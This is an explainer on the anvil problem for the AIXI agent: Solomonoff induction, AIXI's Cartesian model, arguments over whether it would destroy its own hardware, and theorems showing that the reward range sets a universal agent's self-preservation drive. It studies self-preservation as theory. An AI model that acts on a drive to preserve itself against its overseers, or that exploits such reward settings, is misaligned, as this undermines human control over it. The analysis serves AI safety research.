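# The anvil problem: why an agent that places itself outside the world may destroy itself

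## AIXI, Solomonoff induction and the agent outside its world

The anvil problem is a thought experiment about AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. According to the thought experiment, AIXI running on a physical machine could not represent the destruction of that machine, and so might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a standard. Hutter argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If he is right, more computing power will not fix a fault in AIXI, and a designer who approximates AIXI more closely may copy the fault.

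AIXI combines a prediction method Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s with the ordinary rule of decision theory that an agent should take the action with the best expected result.

### The cycle of actions and percepts

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. For a chess player, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to a next action. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the actions and percepts so far.

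In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter stipulates that these are "mutually inaccessible". The anvil problem begins with this stipulation, because it means that the environment can affect the agent only through percepts and cannot directly change the symbols in the agent's calculations.

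### Solomonoff induction

The agent does not know which environment it faces. Take the simpler case first, with no actions and only a string of symbols to continue. Solomonoff considered every program for a universal Turing machine $U$, which is a machine that can imitate any other, and gave a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

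$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$ when coin flips supply its program. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. A very short program can print a million ones in a row, so that string gets a large share of the probability. A million random digits get almost none, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

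The probability that the next symbol is $b$ is $M(xb)$ divided by $M(x)$. Programs whose output has already departed from $x$ drop out of both sums, and the method learns only through this elimination. For a sequence with a computable rule, Hutter takes the difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct symbol at each step, and shows that the squares of these differences, added up over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K$, or about 35 for a rule of 100 bits. Because this total is finite, the differences must approach zero.

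AIXI uses the same construction with environments in place of strings. Its mixture, written $\xi$, is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the percepts up to step $t$ and $a_{1:t}$ for the actions. The double bar separates what an environment $\nu$ produces, on the left, from what it receives, on the right. The set $\mathcal M$ is AIXI's hypothesis class. It contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by printing a series of rising estimates that converges on the true value. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adds that noisy environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. (His formulas weight each program by its own length and not by $K$. Since every program has an equivalent whose length matches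 its complexity to within a constant, the choice makes little difference.)

### From prediction to action

To choose actions, the agent needs a measure of how good a policy is. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight that the agent places on the reward at step $t$, with weights that add up to a finite total, and let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, in this recursive form:

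$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h a_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\Big(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h a_t e_t)\Big)\,\nu(e_t\mid h a_t)$$

For each possible next percept, the formula adds the immediate reward $r_t$ to the value of continuing, then weights the sum by the percept's probability. The value of continuing is the same formula one step later, with the action that $\pi$ picks. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. AIXI is the policy that maximises this value with the mixture $\xi$ in place of $\nu$.

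A toy example shows how the agent updates its weights. The agent can press a button or wait, and it cares only about the next reward, which is 0 or 1. There are two possible environments. In the first, the button does nothing, and the reward is 1 with probability 1/4 whatever the agent does. In the second, pressing always gives a reward of 1 and waiting always gives 0. Suppose the first environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the second 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. (The numbers are invented. No program can compute $K$ in general, and its exact value depends on the choice of universal machine.) The odds start at four to one for the first environment. Pressing has an expected reward of 4/5 × 1/4 + 1/5 × 1 = 0.4 and waiting has 0.2, so the agent presses. The percept is a reward of 1.

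| Environment | Weight before | Probability of the percept | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead button | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| Working button | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/2 |

After one percept, the simpler hypothesis has lost its initial advantage, and the expected reward of pressing again rises to 0.625. A reward of 0 would have permanently ruled out the hypothesis that the button works. AIXI performs this calculation over infinitely many environments and looks ahead over all future steps, alternating between averaging over percepts and choosing the best action.

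AIXItl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, with a limit $t$ on computing time per step and a limit $l$ on program length. Instead of computing $\xi$, it searches among policies, which are programs that output an action and an estimate of the reward to come. Before the first step, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a set length in some formal logic. It keeps the programs of length at most $l$ for which it finds a proof that the estimate never exceeds the true expectation under $\xi$. At each step it runs these programs for time $t$ and takes the action with the highest estimate, counting the estimate as zero if a program has not finished. Hutter proves that no program within the limits, and with a proof short enough for the search, regularly gives a higher justified estimate than AIXItl. The computing time per step is of the order of $2^l\cdot t$, where the factor $2^l$ is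 about $10^{30}$ for a limit of 100 bits. AIXItl changes how the agent finds its action, but $\xi$ still determines what counts as expected reward.

### Missing probability and untaken actions

Some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. No general method can identify these programs in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine for any program whether it will ever stop. AIXI's hypothesis class therefore has to include semimeasures, which assign probabilities that may sum to less than one. Suppose the dead-button environment gave probability 1/4 to a reward of 1 and 7/10 to a reward of 0. The missing 1/20 is the semimeasure loss at that step, the chance that no further percept comes. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies. Normalisation would remove it by rescaling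 the two probabilities to sum to one.

Semimeasures are also the reason for the recursive value function. Hutter's iterative version adds up the rewards along each complete future of $m$ steps, weights the total by the probability of that whole future, and lets $m$ grow without bound. The two versions agree for ordinary probabilities, but with semimeasures the iterative one "conditions on surviving forever", as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it. If the percepts stop with probability 1/100 at every step, the chance of an endless future is zero, so the iterative value of every policy is zero, however much reward would arrive before the end. The recursive value counts that reward and is also easier to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that with the iterative value and an infinite horizon, no program can even produce a series of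 guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's actions. With the recursive value, such a program exists if actions within some small margin of the best are acceptable.

A history is on-policy if the agent's policy would have chosen every action in it, and off-policy otherwise. $\xi$ converges to the true environment for the actions the agent takes, but Martin and colleagues point out that beliefs about other actions need not converge. The toy case shows this if we add a third environment of 6 bits, in which pressing and waiting are both always rewarded. As long as every press brings a reward, the agent has no reason to wait. Each press multiplies the weights of the second and third environments by the same factor, so their odds stay at two to one and the agent never learns what waiting does. The policy can also be undetermined off-policy, because a rule that maximises expected reward from the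 first step may do anything after a history that its own choices never reach. Leike and Hutter exclude this by requiring an optimal policy to attain the best value after every history, reachable or not.

### What makes AIXI Cartesian

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Its actions respond to its percepts, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They cite a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. If the character falls off a cliff, the player can still press the buttons.

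Two separate features of the mathematics place AIXI outside its world. The first is that every environment in the hypothesis class takes actions as input from outside. Leike and Hutter state that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, so it assigns no probability to any action. A hypothesis can still describe a robot with a computer in its chest, down to the last transistor, and give the probability of every camera image that would follow if the computer overheated. But it cannot express that this computer produces the next action. AIXI's calculation therefore selects the best action in every future branch that continues to supply percepts, including those in which the computer has melted.

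The other feature is that AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in its own hypothesis class. If some environment in the class contained AIXI, its percepts would show which action AIXI would take after any given history, and a program could approximate the probability of each action from below. AIXI's choice has probability 1 and every other action has probability 0, so the first estimate to rise above zero would identify the choice. That would make AIXI computable, which it is not. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a suitable universal machine, even coming within a small margin of AIXI's best action is at least as hard as the halting problem. AIXI's history therefore comes in part from a process that none of its hypotheses can contain. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that assigns probabilities to its own actions. They find few useful guarantees for learning those actions, and treat the actions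 as if an adversary had picked them.

AIXItl shows that the two features are separate. It is computable, and the limits $t$ and $l$ apply only to the candidate policies, not to the environments in the mixture $\xi$ used to judge them. Some of those environments are therefore large enough to contain a working copy of AIXItl, but they still receive their actions from outside. An agent of this design that could model its own program would treat the copy as a part of the environment that happens to behave like itself.

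In an embedded agent, a physical part of the world makes the decisions, under the same laws as everything else. Heat, a power cut or a screwdriver can change what the agent decides next, or whether it decides anything. People are embedded agents, and so is any program on a real computer, whatever its model of the world leaves out. Wyeth and Hutter discuss an extreme model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The environment can rewrite those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

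## The anvil argument, premise by premise

The thought experiment began when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, disputed the claim that anyone with enough computing time could build a working AI from AIXItl. He wrote in a blog comment that AIXI and AIXItl would both, sooner or later, "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The agent would be testing some hypothesis that predicts a reward for the experiment. He thought the underlying fault was that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation, so AIXI would find drugs as incomprehensible as suicide.

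In 2014 the writer Rob Bensinger turned the remark into a story. Someone builds AIXI on an imaginary computer with unlimited power, rewards it for scientific exploration, and gives it more freedom as its record improves. Eventually AIXI designs its own experiments and picks up an anvil. Bensinger called the fault immortalism. AIXI compares the percepts it might receive after its hardware is smashed, when it should predict that its percepts will end. Unlike Yudkowsky's agent, Bensinger's has a long record of earning reward from experiments, which makes the last step of the argument easier to believe.

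### The argument in four steps

Neither of them numbered his premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AIXI cannot represent an event that changes its own computation.
2. So AIXI cannot expect its own destruction.
3. So AIXI gives destruction no special cost.
4. At some point, some hypothesis will make the anvil experiment look more rewarding than anything else AIXI could do.

People use the name "anvil problem" for both a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion, that nothing in AIXI's definition guarantees it will protect its hardware, follows from the first three premises. The strong conclusion, that AIXI will destroy itself, also needs the fourth premise and a stricter reading of the third, in which "no special cost" becomes "no cost large enough to outweigh the promised reward". The stricter reading is needed because an agent with no concept of its own death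 might still have learned that a dark screen and no reward follow the fall of an anvil.

An AIXI specialist who answered Bensinger anonymously pressed this point. He saw no real difference between percepts that stop and percepts that turn permanently black with the worst possible reward, and AIXI considers every computable possibility of the second kind. He added that any learner, including a human, may drop the anvil before finding out that this is a bad idea. If he is right, the weak conclusion is true but not specific to AIXI, since no agent that starts from ignorance has such a guarantee. An objection to AIXI in particular has to rest on the first two premises, that is, on AIXI never being able to learn something about itself.

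### What AIXI cannot represent

The first premise is the most secure because it follows from the Cartesian form of AIXI's hypotheses. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes this form as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross.

The premise is narrower than it sounds. AIXI can describe the robot's hardware in detail. It can also represent interference that swaps one action for another after it has chosen, because it treats this as another rule about what its actions do. But it has no hypothesis in which the choice itself comes out differently. The argument also doesn't assume that AIXI would need complete self-knowledge to be safe. The anonymous specialist doubted that any agent can fully understand its own workings, and people foresee their own injuries without knowing how their brains compute anything.

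### Does AIXI expect to outlive its body?

The second premise is that AIXI cannot expect its own destruction. Wei Dai, who works on decision theory, made this premise more precise in an online exchange with Tim Freeman. Freeman thought AIXI could come to understand its body perfectly well.

Dai supposed that a short program $P$ computes the whole universe, including the robot that houses AIXI. $P$ alone does not have the form of an environment, because it doesn't take actions as input. The simplest environment that fits AIXI's history, $E$, is presumably $P$ plus two patches. One patch overrides physics at the robot's output port, so that the port carries whatever action AIXI has chosen. The other reads percepts off the input port. If an anvil crushes the processor in the robot's chest but spares the cables to its arm and from its camera, the output cable goes dead in reality. In $E$, however,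 the patch keeps writing actions onto the cable, the arm keeps moving, and rewards keep arriving. An agent that believed $E$ would look after its arm and camera but place no value on the processor.

Freeman objected that the patches add unnecessary complexity. Once AIXI has seen enough of physics, of similar machines, or of its own circuits, the simplest explanation will be that its actions result from the laws of nature like everything else. An environment with special exceptions to those laws takes a longer program to describe, so AIXI gives it less weight. If physics produces its actions, AIXI should expect to lose its influence on the world when the machine breaks.

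Dai's answer was that an environment with no place for AIXI's actions gives every action the same value, and so cannot guide a choice. The arithmetic is simple. Let $N$ be physics without the output patch, and let $c$ be the reward it predicts, which is the same whatever AIXI does. For any policy $\pi$, the expected reward is a weighted average over environments, in which $w_\nu$ is the current share of environment $\nu$:

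$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=w_N\,c+\sum_{\nu\neq N}w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The first term adds the same amount to every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose $N$ has 99.9 per cent of the weight and predicts a reward of 0.5, while $E$ has the remaining 0.1 per cent and predicts 0.80 for leaving the anvil alone and 0.81 for dropping it. The totals are 0.50030 and 0.50031, so AIXI drops the anvil because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

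Against environments that ignore actions altogether, this answer is conclusive. But Freeman's expectation that a wrecked machine loses its influence does not require such an environment. Consider a third one, $D$, which applies AIXI's actions at the port as long as the processor works and ignores them afterwards. $D$ does distinguish between actions, and it makes the anvil expensive. Before any accident it predicts exactly the same percepts as $E$, so experience leaves the odds between them where the prior put them. If $D$ is $k$ bits longer than $E$, those odds are $2^{-k}$ to one. Let $V$ be the average reward from leaving the anvil alone and $\delta$ the improvement that $E$ predicts from dropping it, and suppose that in $D$ the drop ends all reward. AIXI then prefers to drop the anvil when

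$$\delta>2^{-k}\,V$$

Take a robot that earns 0.8 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. If $D$ costs 10 more bits than $E$, a promised improvement of about 0.0008 is enough to tempt it. If $D$ costs only 2 more bits, the improvement has to exceed 0.2, which would take the reward above its maximum, so nothing could tempt it. (The numbers are invented, but the formula shows what the two sides disagree about: the length of the shortest program that makes control end with the machine.)

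Dai assumed without proof that this program is "presumably" longer than $E$. Whether it is longer depends on where the patch enters. A patch that writes actions onto the output cable still works after the anvil falls, but one that writes them into a register on the chip does not, because nothing carries the signal from the crushed chip to the cable. No percept received so far distinguishes these two programs, and it is far from obvious that a cable is easier to specify than a register. Bensinger imagined AIXI going further and concluding that it would lift heavier objects by telepathy once its clumsy body was out of the way. AIXI does give that idea some probability, but to outweigh $D$, the idea would need a short description of where the actions go after the port is gone.

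Bensinger also argued from simplicity that AIXI could never come to expect a blank stream of percepts after the anvil. He claimed that any program that predicts the past correctly and then switches to blanks will be longer than one that predicts the same past and then continues with garbage. This is plausible if the switch to blanks requires an extra instruction, but much less plausible if the program already contains the physics of cameras, because it would then predict without further instruction that a crushed camera sends no signal.

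So the second premise is true if it means that AIXI has no hypothesis on which it stops choosing. But AIXI's hypothesis class contains many hypotheses on which its choices stop having effects, and these can deter it just as well. Beyond the first two premises, the strong conclusion therefore requires that these hypotheses carry too little weight to matter, which nobody in the exchange showed.

### Existential despair

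Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, applied the equal-value point to a stranger case in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He imagines an agent that approximates AIXI inside an indestructible box, where no anvil can reach it. The box has one wire for the agent's percepts and another for its actions. The universe follows simple laws that the agent can work out. Given a description of the universe, specifying the signals on the wires takes another 10,000 bits.

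Two models predict this agent's percepts perfectly. In Model 1, the agent's actions set the voltage on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, including what the computer in the box does, and the actions given to the model as input have no effect on its predictions. The agent cannot tell the models apart by experiment, because the bits it sends always match the bits that physics predicts for the output wire. The models differ only in what they imply would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But Model 2 doesn't have to specify where the actions enter the world, and Christiano estimates that this makes it about 10,000 bits shorter, which gives it around $10^{3010}$ times the weight. An agent that believed Model 2 would conclude that nothing it does has any effect, which is the despair the title refers to.

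Christiano thinks Model 1 is unlikely to determine the agent's choices, even if Model 2 drops out because it treats all actions alike. Other models lie between the two in length. His deliberately silly example, Model 3, predicts a large reward if the agent sends one particular string of 19 bits, and otherwise ignores the agent's actions. If that rule took 200 bits to write down, it would outweigh Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9800}$, and the agent would send the string, receive nothing, and move on to the next string. If the agent did settle on Model 1, it would believe that it controls the output wire by magic and would be unconcerned about the computer, so the anvil problem would remain. Uncertainty between Model 1 and Model 2 would not help, for the reason Dai gave.

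This is the best available support for the fourth premise because it explains how a hypothesis that rewards something absurd could get enough weight to matter. But readers of the essay objected on several grounds.

One of them pointed out that for every rule that adds reward after a certain string, another rule of about the same length subtracts it, so the two should cancel. Christiano had anticipated this. He compared the situation to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. Critics of the wager reply that an equally possible god might punish believers. Christiano considered it "outlandishly unlikely" that all the strange models would balance. They probably do not balance exactly, but the imbalance need not favour reckless behaviour. An agent that already receives 0.8 out of 1 can gain at most 0.2 from one of these rules and can lose 0.8.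 If the good and bad rules have equal weight, it does better to avoid untried strings, and only an agent near the bottom of its scale has reason to gamble.

Another objection applies to AIXI itself. To predict the percepts, Model 2 has to compute what the machine in the box does, but no environment in AIXI's hypothesis class can compute AIXI's actions. Existential despair is therefore a problem only for approximations of AIXI. Christiano did not expect the difficulty of checking Model 2 to save them. An agent can easily check at almost every step that Model 1 gives the right bit on the output wire, but checking Model 2 means simulating its own computation, which it has time to do for only a few bits. The unchecked bits count against Model 2, but a competent reasoner does not treat every unchecked calculation as an independent coin flip. People believe that physics governs their brains without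 having simulated one. An agent that could watch its own circuits would find still more evidence for Model 2, since it would see the causes of each output bit before the bit reached the wire.

Wyeth, in a comment under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, objected that actions are "free" in AIXI because a hypothesis needs program length to predict percepts but not to produce actions. A model therefore gains no advantage by explaining where the actions come from. That is correct but not sufficient on its own, since Model 1 must still specify where the actions enter the world. Wyeth also argued that as long as AIXI fully controls its actions, it can disregard the possibility that the environment computes them, because that possibility cancels out of the expected reward. This is the equal-value reply that Dai used to show that a correct physical picture cannot protect AIXI. Wyeth used it in AIXI's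 defence, to show that the same picture cannot paralyse it. Both are right about Model 2, but AIXI's behaviour depends on which of the remaining models has the most weight, and neither argument settles that.

### Why drop it at all?

The phrase "just to see what happens" suggests curiosity, which AIXI lacks. It tries something new only when it expects more reward from doing so than from any other course of action, counting the reward it could later earn by using what it learns. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes, AIXI learns reliably only on policy. A false belief about an untried action can therefore last indefinitely. Nobody disputes that some hypothesis predicts a reward for dropping the anvil, but this does not by itself mean that AIXI will ever test it, so the claim that it will do so "at some point" needs a separate argument.

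One such argument starts from the agent's supposed immortality. If AIXI assumes that a failed experiment loses it only one step's reward, it has little to lose by experimenting. Suppose the robot again receives 0.8 per step and cares equally about the next 1,000 steps. Under a hypothesis with share $q$, it would receive a reward of 1 on every step once the anvil has fallen, a total gain of 200. If the hypothesis is false, the robot loses 0.8 on the step it spends testing. The test is worthwhile when $200q > 0.8(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 0.4 per cent. With 10,000 steps ahead, the threshold falls to about 0.04 per cent, so a patient agent that takes its survival for granted will test many unlikely hypotheses.

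This reasoning leaves out the opposite hypothesis, on which the anvil brings a reward of 0 for ever. In that case, the robot would lose 800 in reward over the same 1,000 steps by running the test. If the two hypotheses are equally probable, the expected loss is four times the expected gain, and the robot leaves the anvil where it is. For the strong conclusion to hold, something has to make the rewarding hypothesis more probable than the ruinous one. In Bensinger's story, the agent's history could do this. After years of reward for new experiments, "new experiments bring reward" is a short rule with an excellent record, and the anvil is a new experiment. But an agent that has done years of successful science also knows that anvils damage delicate machinery, including machinery that carries its actions to the world. The story doesn't give enough detail to determine which generalisation the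 agent would favour.

The specialist who answered Bensinger thought AIXI might be easier to supervise than a teenager, because it explores no more than its own expectations justify. He expected "optimistic" AIXI, a proposed variant that explores more, to be much harder to control. The fourth premise is therefore easier to accept for the optimistic variant.

### Wyeth's doubt and Hutter's dualists

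Wyeth has written that he has never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. He accepts that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but denies that this proves it will destroy itself. He suggests that a good approximation of AIXI would form many accurate beliefs about its own hardware, and might even conclude that the machine in the robot's chest is running an approximation of AIXI that works to raise the same reward signal. It would then have a reason to defend the machine as an ally, even if it never identified the machine as itself.

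The suggestion works in some environments and fails in others. In Dai's $E$, the patch overrides whatever the processor sends to the output port, so the processor is no use as an ally. In an environment such as $D$, where the agent's influence depends on a working processor, the agent has a reason to protect the processor whether or not it recognises the program inside. So the argument from alliance depends on the same unsettled question about program lengths.

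According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He reportedly argues that Cartesian dualism is no great handicap in practice, since people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and mostly got along fine.

Human dualists are a good counterexample to the inference from dualism alone to self-destruction, since many people have been dualists and very few of them have tried to destroy themselves. They are weaker evidence about AIXI. Most of them thought that the death of the body would end their dealings with this world, which makes their picture closer to $D$ than to $E$. They also had pain, fear and parents to keep them alive, whatever they believed about the soul. People who cannot feel pain sometimes injure themselves badly, or even die, doing things that others avoid without thinking. When someone raised this with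 Wyeth, he answered that Hutter probably did not have such people in mind, and agreed that it would be sensible to build in some equivalent of pain.

Wyeth and Hutter argued about the anvil for some time before they found that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The definitions differ only in what AIXI does after an off-policy history.

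## Death as the end of the percept stream

The second premise of the anvil argument is that AIXI cannot expect its own destruction. The premise holds in one sense for every hypothesis that Dai, Freeman and Bensinger discussed, because in each one AIXI goes on choosing actions for ever, even where the actions have no effect. Martin and colleagues dispute this. They propose that semimeasure loss, the probability missing from AIXI's predictions, is the chance of death. AIXI would then estimate its chance of death at every step, although Hutter did not include death in AIXI's definition.

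In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter had already mentioned two possible meanings of the missing probability, that the environment ends or that the agent dies, without choosing between them. They called the question of whether an environment can end a philosophical debate and did not take a side. Martin and colleagues worked out how an agent would behave if its environment can end.

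### Two definitions of death

Take a history $h$ followed by an action $a_t$. The semimeasure loss of an environment $\nu$ at that point is

$$L_\nu(h a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h a_t)$$

In the first definition, an agent dies at step $t$ if the environment produces no percept at that step, so the loss is the probability of death. The word "death" fits because the agent can never act again. After the first step, a policy accepts only histories that end in a percept, so without a new percept it has no input and the cycle of actions and percepts cannot restart.

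This definition can express any sequence of death probabilities, such as 1 per cent at each step, or zero for a thousand steps and then one half. For each sequence, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those probabilities as their losses.

The second definition uses a death-state, in which the agent keeps receiving the same death-percept whatever it does. The observation in this percept is irrelevant, since the agent can do nothing about it. The reward, $r^d$, matters because it determines how bad the agent considers dying.

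An environment could have both a death-state and missing probability, giving the agent two ways to die. Martin and colleagues remove this complication in Theorem 5 by showing that a reward maximiser treats missing probability exactly like a death-state with a reward of 0.

### Why missing probability counts as a reward of zero

The proof takes any environment $\mu$ whose percept probabilities can sum to less than one and builds an environment $\mu'$ whose probabilities always sum to one. It does this by adding one percept, the death-percept, with a reward of 0. The ordinary percepts keep the probabilities they had in $\mu$, and the death-percept gets the missing probability. Once the death-percept has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1.

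The recursive value of a policy can also be written as a single sum over future steps $k$:

$$V^\pi_\mu(h)=\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t,\ldots,e_k} r_k\,\mu^\pi(e_t\ldots e_k\mid h)$$

For each step $k$, the inner sum runs over every possible series of percepts up to that step. It multiplies the last reward in each series by $\mu^\pi$, the probability of the series when $\pi$ picks the actions. In $\mu'$, any series without a death-percept has the same probability as in $\mu$. Every percept after a death-percept is also a death-percept, so any series that contains one ends with a reward of 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Every policy therefore has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$, so the best policy is also the same.

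An agent that uses semimeasures thus behaves as if death brought a reward of 0 for ever, although its definition includes no such reward. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. The specialist who answered Bensinger had similarly seen no real difference between percepts that stop and percepts that turn black and carry the worst possible reward. Theorem 5 proves him right when rewards range from 0 to 1, because 0 is then the worst.

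Martin and colleagues also take the agreement between the two definitions as a sign that both capture something fundamental about death. This is weak evidence, because the definitions agree only when the death-reward $r^d$ is 0. With any other value, they would recommend different actions in some environments.

### Rewards above and below zero

The next two theorems concern an agent called AIμ, which knows the true environment $\mu$ from the start. Suppose that some action $a'$ causes certain and immediate death. Every possible next percept then has probability 0, so every term in the value formula is 0, and the value of $a'$ is 0. Suppose also that at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent would have no basis for choosing between actions.

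If no reward is negative, this other action must have a positive value. That value is higher than the value of $a'$, so the agent avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that leaves some chance of another percept has a negative value. A fatal action has a value of 0, which is higher, so the agent takes one whenever it is available (Theorem 8).

A robot that earns a reward of 0.2 at every step while it lives will stay alive, because death is worth 0. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each step of life is worth −0.8 and death is still worth 0, so the robot kills itself at the first opportunity.

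This is odd because the designer has changed only the zero point of the scale. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward makes no difference to which policy is best. Leike and Hutter note that this holds if the environment's probabilities sum to one. To see what goes wrong otherwise, let $S^\pi$ be the share of the agent's future, weighted by how much it cares about each step, that it can expect to live through under policy $\pi$. Adding $d$ to every reward then changes the value of the policy to

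$$V^\pi_{\text{new}}=V^\pi_{\text{old}}+d\,S^\pi$$

If the agent cannot die, $S^\pi$ is 1 for every policy, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. If it can die, a positive $d$ is a bonus for staying alive and a negative $d$ is a penalty for it.

The formula also shows that shifting the rewards can change the agent's behaviour even when none of them is negative. Suppose the robot can keep a safe 0.2 per step or accept a gamble with equal chances of immediate death and 0.5 per step for ever. The gamble is worth 0.25 per step on average, so the robot accepts it. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, safety is worth 1.2 and the gamble only 0.75, so the robot refuses. Any addition above 0.1 has the same effect. Martin and colleagues say that the reward range in a sense "parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive", and they consider using the suicidal setting as a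 safety device.

The effect disappears if the environment model contains an explicit death-state whose reward moves with all the others:

| | Staying alive | Death as missing probability | Death as an explicit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, death is worse than life by 0.2 both before and after the change. So a designer who wants AIXI to avoid death can either keep all rewards at or above 0 or describe death explicitly and give it a low reward.

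Neither theorem applies to an agent whose rewards can be either positive or negative. Martin and colleagues open their paper with David Hume's remark that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation", and such an agent compares living with dying at every step. It will accept a bad period if enough reward follows, and it will choose death if even its best possible future adds up to less than 0.

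Theorem 7 also covers only death that is certain and immediate, so it does not establish a general instinct for survival. An agent with positive rewards may still choose an action that gives it one large reward and kills it at the next step. If the agent places half of all its weight on the next reward, a reward of 1 followed by death is worth 0.5, while surviving with a reward of 0.2 at every step is worth only 0.2. An agent that places a thousandth of its weight on the next reward would value the first option at 0.001 and choose to survive.

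### The older value function

All of these results use the recursive value function. With the older iterative one, an agent ignores any reward it would receive in a future that ends. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, followed by zeros forever. The iterative value of the first action is 0 because its future is finite, so the iterative agent chooses the second, even though it brings less reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that, if missing probability means death, this definition doesn't count the rewards of the first two steps for an agent that dies after them.

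Hutter's original definition adapted the search that game-playing programs use to look ahead through possible moves, and it works as intended when histories never end. Wyeth has suggested that people who accuse AIXI of assuming its own survival may be describing this older version. But both versions have the same beliefs about death. The older, iterative agent can be almost certain that it will die soon and still give weight only to the futures in which it survives.

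Under a constant risk of death, every policy has an iterative value of 0, so an iterative agent has no reason to prefer leaving the anvil alone to dropping it. If the reward is −1 at every step, a recursive agent wants to die at once, while an iterative agent is indifferent between dying at once and dying after a thousand steps, because death cancels all earlier penalties.

### Missing probability as ignorance

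Missing probability entered AIXI's definition because some programs get stuck in a calculation, not as a way to represent death. A stuck program fails to predict the next percept, but it doesn't predict that there will be none. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops this alternative interpretation, in which the missing probability measures ignorance. If AIXI's hypotheses are literal descriptions of how the world might produce percepts, a hypothesis that stops producing them describes a world where percepts end. But the mixture may also be just a practical way to pool the predictions of many programs, none of which needs to be true.

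Under the ignorance reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with one distribution for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the earlier dead-button example, the missing 0.05 could belong to either reward, so the probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.25 and 0.30. The death reading makes that probability exactly 0.25 and assigns the missing 0.05 to death.

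The agent still needs a single number to choose an action. Wyeth and Hutter get one from the Choquet integral, a generalised form of expected value that here gives the lowest expected value in the credal set. In effect, the agent assumes that the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation. A history that breaks off is therefore worth only the rewards received up to that point if the break means death, but those rewards plus the lowest possible reward at every later step if it means ignorance.

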